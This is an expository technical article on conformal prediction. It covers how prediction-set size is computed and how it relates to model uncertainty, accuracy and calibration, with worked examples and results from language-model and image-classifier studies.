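# Prediction-set size as a measure of model uncertainty

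## Prediction sets and how their average size is computed

A prediction set is a set of candidate answers that a procedure returns for one input. The procedure makes the sets large enough to contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. The average number of answers per set is a measure of the model's uncertainty. A model that needs three candidates per question to reach 90% counts as more uncertain than a model that needs one. Researchers use this average to compare models and to compare the difficulty of tasks.

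Suppose two language models answer the same question with options A to D. Both correctly pick A, but one gives A a probability of 0.97, while the other gives A 0.40 and B 0.38. Both answers count equally toward accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) compare such models to two students who choose the same answer with different degrees of understanding, and criticize public leaderboards for omitting this difference.

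A probability of 0.97 from one model need not mean the same as 0.97 from another, since either model may be overconfident. Prediction sets address this by first fixing the coverage, which is the share of inputs whose recorded answer is in the prediction set. If coverage is held at 90% for both models, the numbers of answers they need to reach it are at least in the same unit.

### Split conformal prediction

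The method that builds the sets is conformal prediction. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and n labelled examples that the model did not see in training. The literature calls these examples the calibration set. "Held-out examples" is a safer name, because calibration also means something else (defined further down). The user picks an error rate α, the share of misses to allow, so α = 0.1 asks for 90% coverage. The steps are these:

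1. Choose a scoring rule s(x, y) that gives a number to every pair of an input x and a candidate answer y. The number is high when the answer fits the input badly in the model's estimate.
2. Score the recorded answer of each held-out example, which yields n numbers.
3. Sort the numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the cut-off. The brackets mean "round up".
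4. For a new input, score every candidate answer and keep each one whose score is at or below the cut-off.

The average set size is the mean number of answers in the prediction sets over a test set of m inputs: (|C(x₁)| + … + |C(xₘ)|) / m, where C(x) is the prediction set for x. Computing it doesn't require labels for the test inputs, although checking the coverage does.

The coverage guarantee depends on the position used in step 3. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, that position is 18. Adding the score of the new input's right answer to the 19 held-out scores gives 20 scores. If nothing distinguishes the new example from the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the sorted order. The set misses the right answer only if that score falls in one of the top two places, so coverage is 18/20, or 90%.

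In general, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state it,

1 − α ≤ P(right answer is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1),

where the upper half also requires that no two scores tie. With very few held-out examples the position in step 3 can exceed n. At α = 0.1 this happens with eight or fewer. Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, deal with the case by adding infinity to the list of scores, so that the cut-off becomes infinite and the set contains every answer.

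The precise condition for nothing to set the new example apart is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n+1 examples is equally probable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, list two common ways to get it: independent draws from one distribution and random sampling without replacement from a fixed pool. Splitting a benchmark at random satisfies exchangeability, but setting the cut-off on one subject and applying it to another generally does not. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) set the cut-off for LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model, on high-school computer science questions and tested it on business ethics. Coverage was around 83% instead of 90%.

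The guarantee holds for any model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it holds even if the scores are random noise, in which case the sets are random samples of the answers, large enough to reach the target coverage. On a four-option test with α = 0.1, noise scores put each option in the set 90% of the time, so the average size is 3.6. The average size cannot fall below the coverage, which is about 0.9, because every set that contains the right answer has at least one answer in it. Useful models have average sizes between these two figures. People look at the size because coverage is the same at both extremes.

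### What "on average" leaves open

The 90% coverage is an average over both the inputs and the draw of held-out examples, so a particular draw may give higher or lower coverage. For independent examples and scores without ties, the standard deviation of coverage across draws is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 examples per draw and about 0.9 points with 1,000. A small difference in average set size between two models can therefore occur because one model's cut-off happened to be slightly high.

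The average over inputs matters more for interpretation, because it allows a procedure to cover 99% of easy inputs and only 60% of hard ones. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, discuss an example in which 95% of the inputs belong to one class. A procedure that always returned that class alone would have 95% coverage but would never cover the rare class. A guarantee for each input would be preferable, but Sadinle and colleagues cite a result showing that, for continuous inputs, a procedure that guaranteed this whatever the distribution of the data would have to return all the answers every time.

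Sometimes a prediction set's contents show whether it includes the true label. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) gives the example of a problem with two possible labels and 95% coverage, where a set with both labels must be right and an empty set must be wrong. Both kinds of set can occur while the method is right 95% of the time overall, so the 95% describes the method and is not the probability that a particular set is right.

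### Two scoring rules, LAC and APS

Everything above holds for any scoring rule, but set size depends heavily on which rule the user picks. Most work on classification uses one of two rules. Below, p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y on input x.

LAC, short for the "least ambiguous" classifiers in the title by Sadinle and colleagues, uses

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x).

If the cut-off is q, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q, and this threshold is the same for every input. Sadinle and colleagues proved that if the model's probabilities are the true ones, no other rule reaches the same coverage with a smaller average set size.

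A loss function from *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) shows why. The loss is 1 for each answer in the set, plus 1/λ if the set misses the correct answer. Adding an answer with probability p increases the loss by 1 and reduces the expected penalty for a miss by p/λ, so an answer is worth including exactly when p is at least λ. This threshold is the same for all inputs. The smallest average set size for a given coverage therefore comes from including the most probable answers across all inputs, which leaves few answers in the sets for inputs where every answer is improbable.

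This thrift is also the usual complaint about LAC. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, observed that one threshold for easy and hard inputs alike often gives poor coverage on particular kinds of input, even when the model has learned the correct probabilities. Their alternative, APS (adaptive prediction sets), starts from what one would do with perfect knowledge: add answers from the most to the least probable until their summed probability reaches 1 − α. Real models do not have the true probabilities, so the held-out examples supply a corrected cut-off for the sum. If sets holding 93% of the model's probability turn out to cover 90% of the held-out answers, the cut-off is 93%. Sort the probabilities for an input as p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ …, and let y be the k-th most probable answer. Then

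s(x, y) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ.

Three versions of this rule are called APS, and they give sets of different sizes. The plain version keeps the answers whose summed probability is at or below the cut-off. Angelopoulos and Bates also keep the next answer, which takes the sum over the cut-off, so that no set is empty. Romano and colleagues replace the last term pₖ with U·pₖ, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, so the set includes the borderline answer only some of the time and coverage stays close to the target.

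*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the rule for building the sets affects their average size. The paper compares two rules using the same network on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, at α = 0.1. APS gave sets with an average of 19 answers, while the paper's own variant, which adds a penalty for answers far down the ranking, gave an average of 2. Both had almost exactly the requested coverage. The paper attributes the difference to the long tail of tiny probabilities, where the order of the classes is mostly chance. If the right answer is deep in that tail for even a few percent of inputs, APS has to include many wrong answers to reach it.

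### A worked example

In the earlier case of 19 held-out examples and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. If this score is 0.72 under LAC, LAC keeps answers with a probability of at least 0.28. The table gives the set sizes for three new inputs with four options each, assuming this LAC cut-off and an APS cut-off of 0.955.

| Model's probabilities | LAC | LAC, empty set replaced by top answer | APS, plain | APS, with the answer that crosses the cut-off |
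|---|---|---|---|---|
| .55, .30, .10, .05 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| .90, .06, .03, .01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| .27, .26, .24, .23 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Average set size | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The APS column is easiest to check from the running sums, since APS keeps the answers whose sums are at or below 0.955. The top row's sums are .55, .85, .95 and 1.00, so it keeps three answers. The middle row keeps only one, because its first sum is .90 and its second is .96. The bottom row's sums are .27, .53, .77 and 1.00, so it keeps three. For a given cut-off, the randomised version would fall between the last two columns, though its cut-off would usually be lower.

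The last input has almost flat probabilities, so it is intuitively the most uncertain of the three, but LAC gives it the smallest set. No option reaches 0.28, so the set is empty and its size of zero lowers the average. The loss function above counts a miss as 1/0.28, or about 3.6 answers. Including the top answer, which has probability 0.27, would reduce the expected loss by about 0.96 but add 1 for the larger set, so the empty set has a slightly lower expected loss.

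Empty sets of this kind can occur only if the probability bar is above 1/K, where K is the number of options, because the top answer always has a probability of at least 1/K. With four options, the bar has to exceed 0.25. That happens when the model gives more than 0.25 to the recorded answer on roughly 90% of the held-out examples, so empty sets are more likely with strong models and lenient error rates. A model that gave every option exactly 0.25 on every question would have a bar of 0.25 and produce full sets of four. An input with evenly spread probabilities therefore gets an empty set only when the other inputs are mostly easier.

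Plain APS also produces empty sets, but when the model is very confident rather than very unsure. If the top answer has probability 0.97, the first running sum already exceeds the 0.955 threshold, so the set is empty. An average that includes empty sets therefore means something different under each rule.

There is no agreement on how to handle empty sets. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, call an empty prediction "superefficient", and some of the criteria they discuss reward it, on the ground that a small, controlled number of warnings about unusual inputs is useful. Sadinle and colleagues offer two ways to remove empty sets. The quicker one fills each with the answer of an ordinary classifier, as in the second LAC column. The slower one gradually lowers the thresholds until every input has an answer. Filling can only raise coverage,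 but it also gives the flattest input a set of one, which makes it look just like the confident input in the middle row. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, also point out that filling removes a warning, and note that one can report the warning separately. A report that uses size to measure uncertainty should at least state how many sets were empty and whether they count as 0 or 1, since that choice alone changes the average in the example by a third.

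### How size came to stand for uncertainty

Set size was first used to judge prediction procedures, with a large average counting against the procedure. Shafer and Vovk distinguish validity (reaching the stated coverage) from efficiency (doing so with sets small enough to be informative). Early work mostly measured efficiency by counting how many sets contained one answer, several or none. *From conformal to probabilistic prediction* (2014) lists set size among four criteria, and Vovk and colleagues treat its average as the "N criterion", where N stands for number. In 2024, Dhillon and colleagues wrote that most practical applications compare algorithms by error frequency and average set size.

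Set size came to be read as a measure of the model's uncertainty as well as of the rule's efficiency. Angelopoulos, Bates and their co-authors wanted sets on ImageNet to be smaller for easy images than for hard ones, so that a set's size would indicate how hard that image was. Kumar and colleagues applied this idea to language models, treating set size as the model's uncertainty about a question. Ye and colleagues then used the average size as a benchmark score. But the same network can average 19 answers under one rule and 2 under another, so a large average may reflect a wasteful rule rather than an uncertain model.

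Zhang and Bates write that the information-theoretic basis for treating set size as a measure of uncertainty "remains poorly understood", and they supply part of it. Extra information about a model's inputs should reduce the average set size. They prove that under the LAC rule this reduction lies between two measures of how informative the extra information is about the answer, apart from error terms for an imperfect model and a finite number of held-out examples. Averaging the same family of measures over all values of λ gives Shannon's mutual information exactly. The result is good support for comparing sets made with and without some piece of information, but weaker support for ranking two models that receive the same input, because neither has extra information and any difference in their set sizes falls within the error terms.

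### Ambiguity, ignorance and calibration

Angelopoulos and Bates write that prediction sets grow when the model is uncertain "or the image is intrinsically hard". These are quite different situations, so treating set size as a measure of uncertainty leaves open what the uncertainty is about.

Ambiguity is variation in the right answer itself, because several answers are acceptable or because labellers disagree. Ask for a synonym of "quick", offer both "fast" and "rapid", and record whichever one the question's author happened to prefer. A model with perfect knowledge of English would still have to split its probability between the two. The technical name is aleatoric uncertainty. (Sadinle and colleagues use the word "ambiguity" for the expected set size, which is a different thing.)

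Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true distribution of answers, which better knowledge would close. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a lack of information. A model that splits its probability between two cities when asked for the capital of a country has this kind of uncertainty, since the question has one right answer. The gap can also be large when the model puts most of its probability on one answer. A model that puts 0.95 on the wrong capital has a larger gap than one that splits its probability evenly between the right city and a wrong one, but its prediction set will usually be smaller.

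A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right, and the same holds at every other level. Calibration is a property of the model's probabilities over many questions and is separate from coverage, which is a property of the prediction sets. Conformal prediction achieves the target coverage even for badly calibrated models, because it adjusts the cut-off until the sets reach that coverage on held-out examples.

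## How average set size relates to accuracy

When a question has exactly one right answer, a prediction set either contains that answer or misses it, and everything else in the set is wrong. Averaging over a test set gives an identity:

average set size = coverage + average number of wrong answers per set.

Conformal prediction holds coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, close to 1 − α for every model, so differences in average set size between models come almost entirely from the wrong answers. In 2024, Ye and colleagues reported an average set size of 1.65 for GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. Coverage was 90%, so the sets contained an average of 0.90 right answers and 0.75 wrong ones. Sadinle and colleagues proved that, among classifiers with the same error rate in each class, one that minimises the chance of including each wrong label also has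 the smallest average set size.

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's top answer is right, limits how small the average set can be at a given coverage. LAC and APS both add answers from the top down, so a set that includes a lower-ranked right answer also includes the model's wrong first choice. A model with 70% accuracy needs at least 20% of its sets to include both in order to reach 90% coverage. Its sets then contain, on average, at least 0.9 right answers and 0.2 wrong ones, so the average size is at least 1.1. For an accuracy A below the target coverage 1 − α, the minimum average size is 2(1 − α) − A.

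Most models' average set sizes are well above the lower limit set by their accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy of 81.75% accounts for only about 0.09 of the 0.75 wrong answers in its average set. Some of the rest comes from the scoring rules, since Ye and colleagues average the results of LAC with those of APS, which usually gives larger sets. The upper limit is much higher. If a model with 70% accuracy gives the right answer almost no probability whenever it errs, the cut-off has to be so lenient that nearly every option gets into nearly every set, and the average can reach 3.9 out of 4. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) names accuracy and calibration as two properties of a classifier that determine its average set size, and treats both as acting through the quality of the scores.

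### The average size for a model that knows nothing

Take questions with K options in random order, and a model whose scores carry no information about which option is right. Any set of k options then contains the right one with probability k/K. Averaged over all questions, coverage equals the average size divided by K, so

average set size = K × coverage.

At 90% coverage this is 0.9K, which gives the 3.6 answers out of 4 mentioned earlier for random scores. Of these, 2.7 are wrong.

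The 0.9K figure depends on the random order. In the earlier example, where one of two classes has 95% of the inputs, always returning that class gives an average set size of 1, well below 0.9K, which is 1.8 for two classes.

Falcon-7B, an open model, was close to guessing on the five tasks Ye and colleagues tested it on, with accuracy between 24% and 26% and average set sizes between 3.60 and 3.92. Each question had six options, but the researchers had added two of them, "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. A model that can rule out those two but can't distinguish among the other four should have an average set size of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, rather than the 5.4 that 0.9K gives for six options. The average set size for a model that is guessing therefore depends on how many options are plausible.

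### Three models with 70% accuracy

Between these limits, set size depends on how highly a model ranks the right answer when its top answer is wrong, which accuracy doesn't measure. For example, three models might each get 70% of four-option questions right and have sets with exactly 90% coverage, with the questions chosen at random whenever only some need a borderline answer.

Whenever the runner-up model's top answer is wrong, its second answer is correct. Returning only the top answer gives 70% coverage, and adding the second answer to every set would gain 30 points. Reaching 90% coverage takes only 20 of those points, so two-thirds of the questions get a second answer. The average set size is therefore 1 + 2/3 = 1.67.

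When the scattered model errs, the right answer is equally likely to be any of the other three. Each extra answer adds 10 points of coverage, so every set needs two extra answers and the average set size is 3.0.

The all-or-nothing model is certain and right on 60% of the questions and guesses on the other 40%. A quarter of its guesses are right, so its accuracy is 70%. One answer per set is enough on the certain questions, which gives 60 points of coverage. Reaching 90% coverage takes another 30 points from the guessed questions, so each of those sets must include three of the four options. The average set size is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

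| Model | Size at 80% coverage | Size at 90% | Size at 95% | Sets at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.83 | one answer on a third of questions, two on the rest |
| Scattered | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.50 | three answers on every question |
| All-or-nothing | 1.40 | 1.80 | 2.00 | one answer on 60% of questions, three on 40% |

The runner-up model and the scattered model have the same accuracy, but their average set sizes differ by almost a factor of two. This makes one more useful than the other to someone who will check a shortlist by hand.

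Average set size separates the runner-up model from the all-or-nothing model much less clearly. Their averages are 1.67 and 1.80, although the first narrows every question to two options with no indication of when it is wrong, and the second answers some questions correctly with certainty and guesses on the rest. With 99 held-out questions, the standard deviation of coverage across draws is about 3 percentage points, which alone moves either average by 0.10 to 0.12. The randomised version of APS would widen the gap somewhat. It aims for 90% coverage on both the certain and the guessed questions, so the all-or-nothing model's average would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 1.98, while the runner-up model's would stay at 1.67.

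As the table shows, changing the coverage doesn't help here either, though it does in other cases. Zhang and Bates constructed two input features that carry almost the same amount of Shannon information about the answer. One shrinks the sets more when the requested coverage is above 60%, and the other shrinks them more at lower levels, so the average set size at a single coverage level doesn't show that their order reverses.

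The two models differ in their accuracy within each set size. The runner-up model is right 70% of the time whether the set has one answer or two, because the questions that got a second answer were chosen at random. The all-or-nothing model is right on 100% of its sets of one and 25% of its sets of three.

### Accuracy at each set size

Ye and colleagues published this breakdown in 2024 for InternLM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on MMLU questions with six options. The model's overall accuracy was 48%.

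| Set size | Accuracy with LAC (%) | Accuracy with APS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.39 | 92.69 |
| 2 | 59.77 | 82.21 |
| 3 | 40.55 | 63.70 |
| 4 | 40.07 | 41.71 |
| 5 | 31.50 | 34.92 |
| 6 | 13.43 | no sets |

InternLM-7B is clearly more like the all-or-nothing model than the runner-up model, since its sets are small mostly when it is right. Its 13.43% accuracy at set size six is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four real options. Under LAC, a set of six requires fairly even probabilities across the options, so the model probably sometimes chose one of the two filler options.

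The top row also shows that the 90% coverage guarantee applies to the average over all sets and may not hold for sets of a particular size. Each set in that row contains only the model's top answer, so coverage equals accuracy. Under LAC, both are 80%, and higher coverage among larger sets brings the average up to 90%. APS returns a single answer only when the top answer has a very high probability, so its single-answer sets are more likely to be right.

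Kumar and colleagues found the same downward trend for LLaMA-13B in all 16 MMLU subjects they tested. They proposed using set size as a filter, for example by sending disease-screening questions with large sets to a human reviewer. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) argues that keeping only single-label sets to raise accuracy is a misuse of conformal prediction. Such sets tend to be more accurate, it argues, because the network's own confidence is informative, but conformal prediction neither controls nor guarantees their accuracy.

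The objection is right about the guarantee. Filtering by set size would not improve accuracy with the runner-up model, which has valid 90% coverage and is no more accurate on its sets of one than elsewhere. But the objection doesn't refute Kumar and colleagues' observation that the filter works on a real model. Anyone who needs an accuracy guarantee can use selective classification, the alternative *Pitfalls* discusses. It uses held-out examples to choose a confidence threshold above which the accuracy of the accepted answers reaches a target with high probability. This can take a lot of data. On CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images used in cancer detection, the estimated accuracy stopped rising once the method had rejected 40% of the images, and improving it further would have required far more held-out examples.

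### What is proved about the expected size

Dhillon and colleagues derived an exact formula for the expected size of split conformal sets. It holds for any scoring rule and any number n of independent held-out examples. For scores that take separate values r, it reads

expected size = Σ P(cut-off ≥ r) × N(r),

where the sum runs over all values r and N(r) is the average number of answers per new input that have the score r. The formula adds up every answer's chance of getting into the set. The first factor is a binomial probability, because the cut-off is at or above r exactly when fewer than ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ held-out scores are below r.

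One case in the paper isolates the effect of accuracy. Give the model's top answer a score of 0 and every other answer a score of 1, which discards everything except the model's choice. If enough of the held-out top answers are right, the cut-off is 0 and every set has one answer. Otherwise the cut-off is 1 and every set has all K. The formula becomes

expected size = 1 + (K − 1) × P(too few held-out top answers are right).

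With four options, α = 0.1 and 1,000 held-out questions, each prediction set contains one option if the model answers at least 901 of those questions correctly, and all four otherwise. The expected set size is therefore about 1.04 for a model with 92% accuracy and about 3.9 for one with 88% accuracy. Set size computed this way mainly shows whether accuracy is above or below 90%.

Dhillon and colleagues ran this rule and LAC on ten public datasets with random forests, a standard type of classifier. On Adult, which has two classes, the average set size was 2.00 with the right-or-wrong score and 1.11 with LAC. On Landsat, which has six classes, the averages were 4.79 and 1.02. The 4.79 average had a standard deviation of 2.14, which is consistent with sets that had all six classes in about three-quarters of the runs and one class in the rest, as expected when accuracy is very near 90%. LAC's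 sets are smaller because it uses the classifier's probabilities to determine when a second answer is worth adding and which one to add.

The paper also shows that one scoring function produces sets no larger on average than another if N(r) is the same for both and its scores for the right answers are shifted towards lower values. With the right-or-wrong score, N(r) never changes, so higher accuracy can never increase the expected size. Under LAC, N(r) depends on the model and the data, so the theorem doesn't apply. A more accurate model can then have larger sets, and Ye and colleagues found pairs of models where this happened. For rules like LAC, the formula's unknown quantities have to be estimated from labelled examples. In the ten experiments, the set sizes calculated this way were within 0.01 of the LAC averages over 1,000 runs.

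There is also a lower bound that no model can beat. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, use classical relations between entropy and error to explain why sets cannot be arbitrarily small when the input leaves the answer hard to predict. One such relation, Fano's inequality, gives

log₂(average size) ≥ H − h(α) − α log₂ K

if empty sets count as one. H is the entropy in bits of the true distribution of answers given the question, averaged over questions, and h(α) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α. With four options and α = 0.1, the two subtracted terms come to 0.67 bits. If all four answers are truly equally likely, H is 2 bits and the bound is 2.5 answers, while the actual minimum is 3.6, so it is rather loose. For questions with one settled answer H is zero and the bound says nothing, which means that large sets there are never unavoidable. Questions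 with several acceptable answers are another matter.

### When accuracy exceeds the requested coverage

Once accuracy passes 1 − α, the top answer alone provides enough coverage, and the sets shrink to about one answer each. At α = 0.1, a model with 92% accuracy and a model with 99% accuracy can both return only their top answer every time, for an average set size of 1.00.

If empty sets count as zero, a small difference in average size reappears. Suppose each model leaves just enough sets empty, at random, to bring coverage down to 90%. The averages are then 0.90/0.92 = 0.98 and 0.90/0.99 = 0.91. This gap comes entirely from the empty sets and disappears if the user fills them with the model's top answer. Averages below 1 are common on easy tasks. Dhillon and colleagues' LAC averages were between 0.91 and 0.99 on six of the ten datasets. Sadinle and colleagues take empty sets of this kind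 as a sign that the classes are well separated and that the user could reasonably ask for higher coverage.

Current language models are in this position on tests that were recently hard. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes GPQA Diamond as 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions on which experts with PhDs score 65%. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists six models from three companies, with scores from 92.6% to 96.0%. By the calculation above, the lowest and highest scorers would have average set sizes of about 0.97 and 0.94 at α = 0.1. If half of the 198 questions are used to set the cut-off, coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is as large as the difference between those two sizes. More generally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that evaluations meant to be challenging for years are now saturated within months.

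The remedy is a smaller allowed error rate, α. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, proposes either setting α to half the model's own error rate, (1 − A)/2, or averaging the set size over all α from near 0 up to 1 − A. For the GPQA scores above, the first proposal gives α = 0.037 for the weakest model and α = 0.02 for the strongest. Boman designed these measures to compare score functions. They are less suited to comparing models, because the more accurate model has to meet a stricter coverage target, so the average set sizes are not directly comparable.

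Using α = 0.02 for all six models would avoid that, but it requires more held-out questions than GPQA Diamond can easily provide. With fewer than 49 held-out questions, the cut-off is infinite and every set contains all the options. With 99, the cut-off is the second-highest held-out score, so two badly worded or mislabelled questions could determine the average set size for the whole test.

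## How average set size relates to calibration

A miscalibrated model can still reach its coverage target, and miscalibration doesn't necessarily change the prediction sets. An overconfident model may give its lower-ranked answers so little probability that LAC has to include every answer with a probability above 0.02 to reach 90% coverage. A more cautious model might need a threshold of 0.20 on the same questions. If both models rank all the question-answer pairs in the same order by probability, they return identical sets.

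Prediction sets depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score, for example, would leave the same held-out example at the cut-off and the same candidate answers at or below it. Overconfidence that distorts the scores without changing their order therefore does not affect average set size.

The standard way to make a model more or less confident is to change its softmax temperature, T. A classifier computes a number z_j, called a logit, for each option j and converts these numbers into probabilities:

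p_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ exp(z_k/T), summing over all options k.

Temperature scaling means choosing a temperature, T, on labelled examples to improve calibration. A higher T moves the probabilities closer together, and a lower T pushes the highest towards 1. Changing T doesn't change the ranking of the options within a question, so accuracy stays the same.

Most studies measure calibration by expected calibration error. They sort questions into bins by the probability of the model's top answer and compare that probability with the accuracy in each bin. Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, write it as

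calibration error = Σ (share of questions in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

### With two options, temperature never changes a LAC set

For a question with two options, let d be the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. The softmax formula then reduces to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

At every temperature T, an answer's probability p rises with d, which doesn't depend on T. Sorting all question-answer pairs by probability therefore gives the same order at every temperature, so the same held-out example always sets the cut-off. A candidate answer enters the set exactly when its d is at least as large as the d of that example's recorded answer, so changing the temperature doesn't change any LAC set.

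Calibration error does change. Suppose a model sees clear and unclear questions equally often. At T = 1, it gives its top answer a probability of 0.90 on clear questions and 0.60 on unclear ones, and it is right 90% and 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The table shows what happens at α = 0.1 with plenty of held-out examples.

| T | Top probability, clear questions | Top probability, unclear questions | LAC bar | Calibration error | Average set size |
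|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | over 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 1.5 |

In each row, the prediction sets contain one answer for the clear questions and both answers for the unclear ones. Coverage is 95% rather than 90% because many scores tie. A model with an average set size of 1.5 can be perfectly calibrated, seriously overconfident or seriously underconfident, so average set size doesn't show whether a model is calibrated.

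Plain APS has the same immunity with two classes, because the running sum is always 1 at the second class, but the randomised version does not. The choice of rule still matters with two classes. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025) reports that, at 90% coverage, three particle-physics classifiers produced mostly one-class sets under LAC and many more two-class sets under APS.

### Why three or more options are different

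With more than two options, an answer's probability depends on the gaps between its score and those of several rivals, and temperature changes how much each gap matters. For example, suppose one question has probabilities 0.48, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.02 at T = 1, and another has 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. The first question's top answer has the higher probability at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 it has 0.50 and the second question's top answer has 0.69. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of an answer with several weak rivals much more than that of an answer with one equal rival. Once the order of answers across questions has changed, no cut-off can restore all the old sets.

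Temperature scaling may hardly change the average set size, because some LAC sets grow while others shrink. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on 2,816 English medical exam questions with four options. Temperature scaling, with T around 8.7, cut the calibration error from 0.39 to 0.07. The average LAC set size stayed at 2.51 answers, and coverage stayed at 90.5%. But the share of one-answer sets fell from 30% to 23%, and the share of sets with all four options fell from 33% to 25%.

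In the same experiment, Jais-adapted-7B, a model built for Arabic, had a calibration error of only 0.04 on the English questions after scaling, yet its sets averaged 3.44 answers. Unscaled Qwen had about nine times the calibration error and much smaller sets. Qwen answered 56% of the questions correctly and Jais 37%, so Jais's probabilities accurately reflected its low accuracy.

APS is more sensitive because it adds up probabilities, including those of unlikely answers. Dabah and Tirer (2024) prove in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* that raising the temperature T lowers every running sum except the final total of 1, unless the probabilities were already equal. The cut-off is one of these sums, so it falls too. Whether sets grow depends on whether the cut-off falls further than the sums for a new input.

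Suppose the held-out example that sets the cut-off has probabilities .40, .30, .20 and .10, and its recorded answer is the third. The cut-off is 0.90 at T = 1 and 0.84 at T = 2. For a new input with probabilities .88, .07, .03 and .02, the running sums drop much further than the cut-off does, the first from 0.88 to 0.62 and the second from 0.95 to 0.79. Plain APS therefore keeps one answer at T = 1 and two at T = 2.

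Dabah and Tirer argue that this case is typical because hard examples, which tend to set the cut-off, already have fairly flat probabilities, while most new inputs have a dominant top answer that loses a lot of probability. Dabah and Tirer's theorem covers only small steps away from a hard example's probabilities, so it makes growth in set size likely but doesn't guarantee it. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, prove that an upper limit on the expected APS size falls as T falls. The expected size itself need not fall, and with two options plain APS sets stay exactly the same.

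### What the temperature studies found

Dabah and Tirer compared average set sizes before and after temperature scaling for image classifiers at α = 0.1. They used ImageNet and two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. RAPS is the variant of APS that penalises low-ranked answers, and the APS and RAPS sets here are randomised.

| Data and network | T chosen | LAC | APS | RAPS |
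|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

Coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 90% throughout. The growth was spread across many images. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the images got larger sets, about half kept the same size, and the few whose sets shrank changed by less. Set sizes on CIFAR-10 barely changed because the networks' accuracy, about 95%, was above the requested coverage. Dabah and Tirer also prove that temperature affects coverage only through misclassified inputs, but the proof requires every set to include the top answer. LAC does not meet this requirement, since its average set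 size of 0.91 means that some sets were empty.

On CIFAR-100, Xi and colleagues tried six calibration methods, two of which change how the model is trained. All six lowered the calibration error, from 8.8% to between 3.0% and 4.4%, and increased the average APS set size from 4.9 to between 6.7 and 12.5. They found no clear trend under LAC. Temperature scaling raised one network's average set size from 2.23 to 2.34 and lowered two others' by 0.05 or less.

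For an ImageNet network whose APS sets averaged 9.06 answers, choosing the temperature to make the sets small gave T = 0.705 and an average of 4.79. Ordinary temperature scaling had raised the average to 12.1 while reducing the calibration error from 3.69% to 2.24%. A small APS average can therefore result from tuning the model towards overconfidence. At temperatures below about 0.2, the sets grow again because the computer rounds small probabilities to zero.

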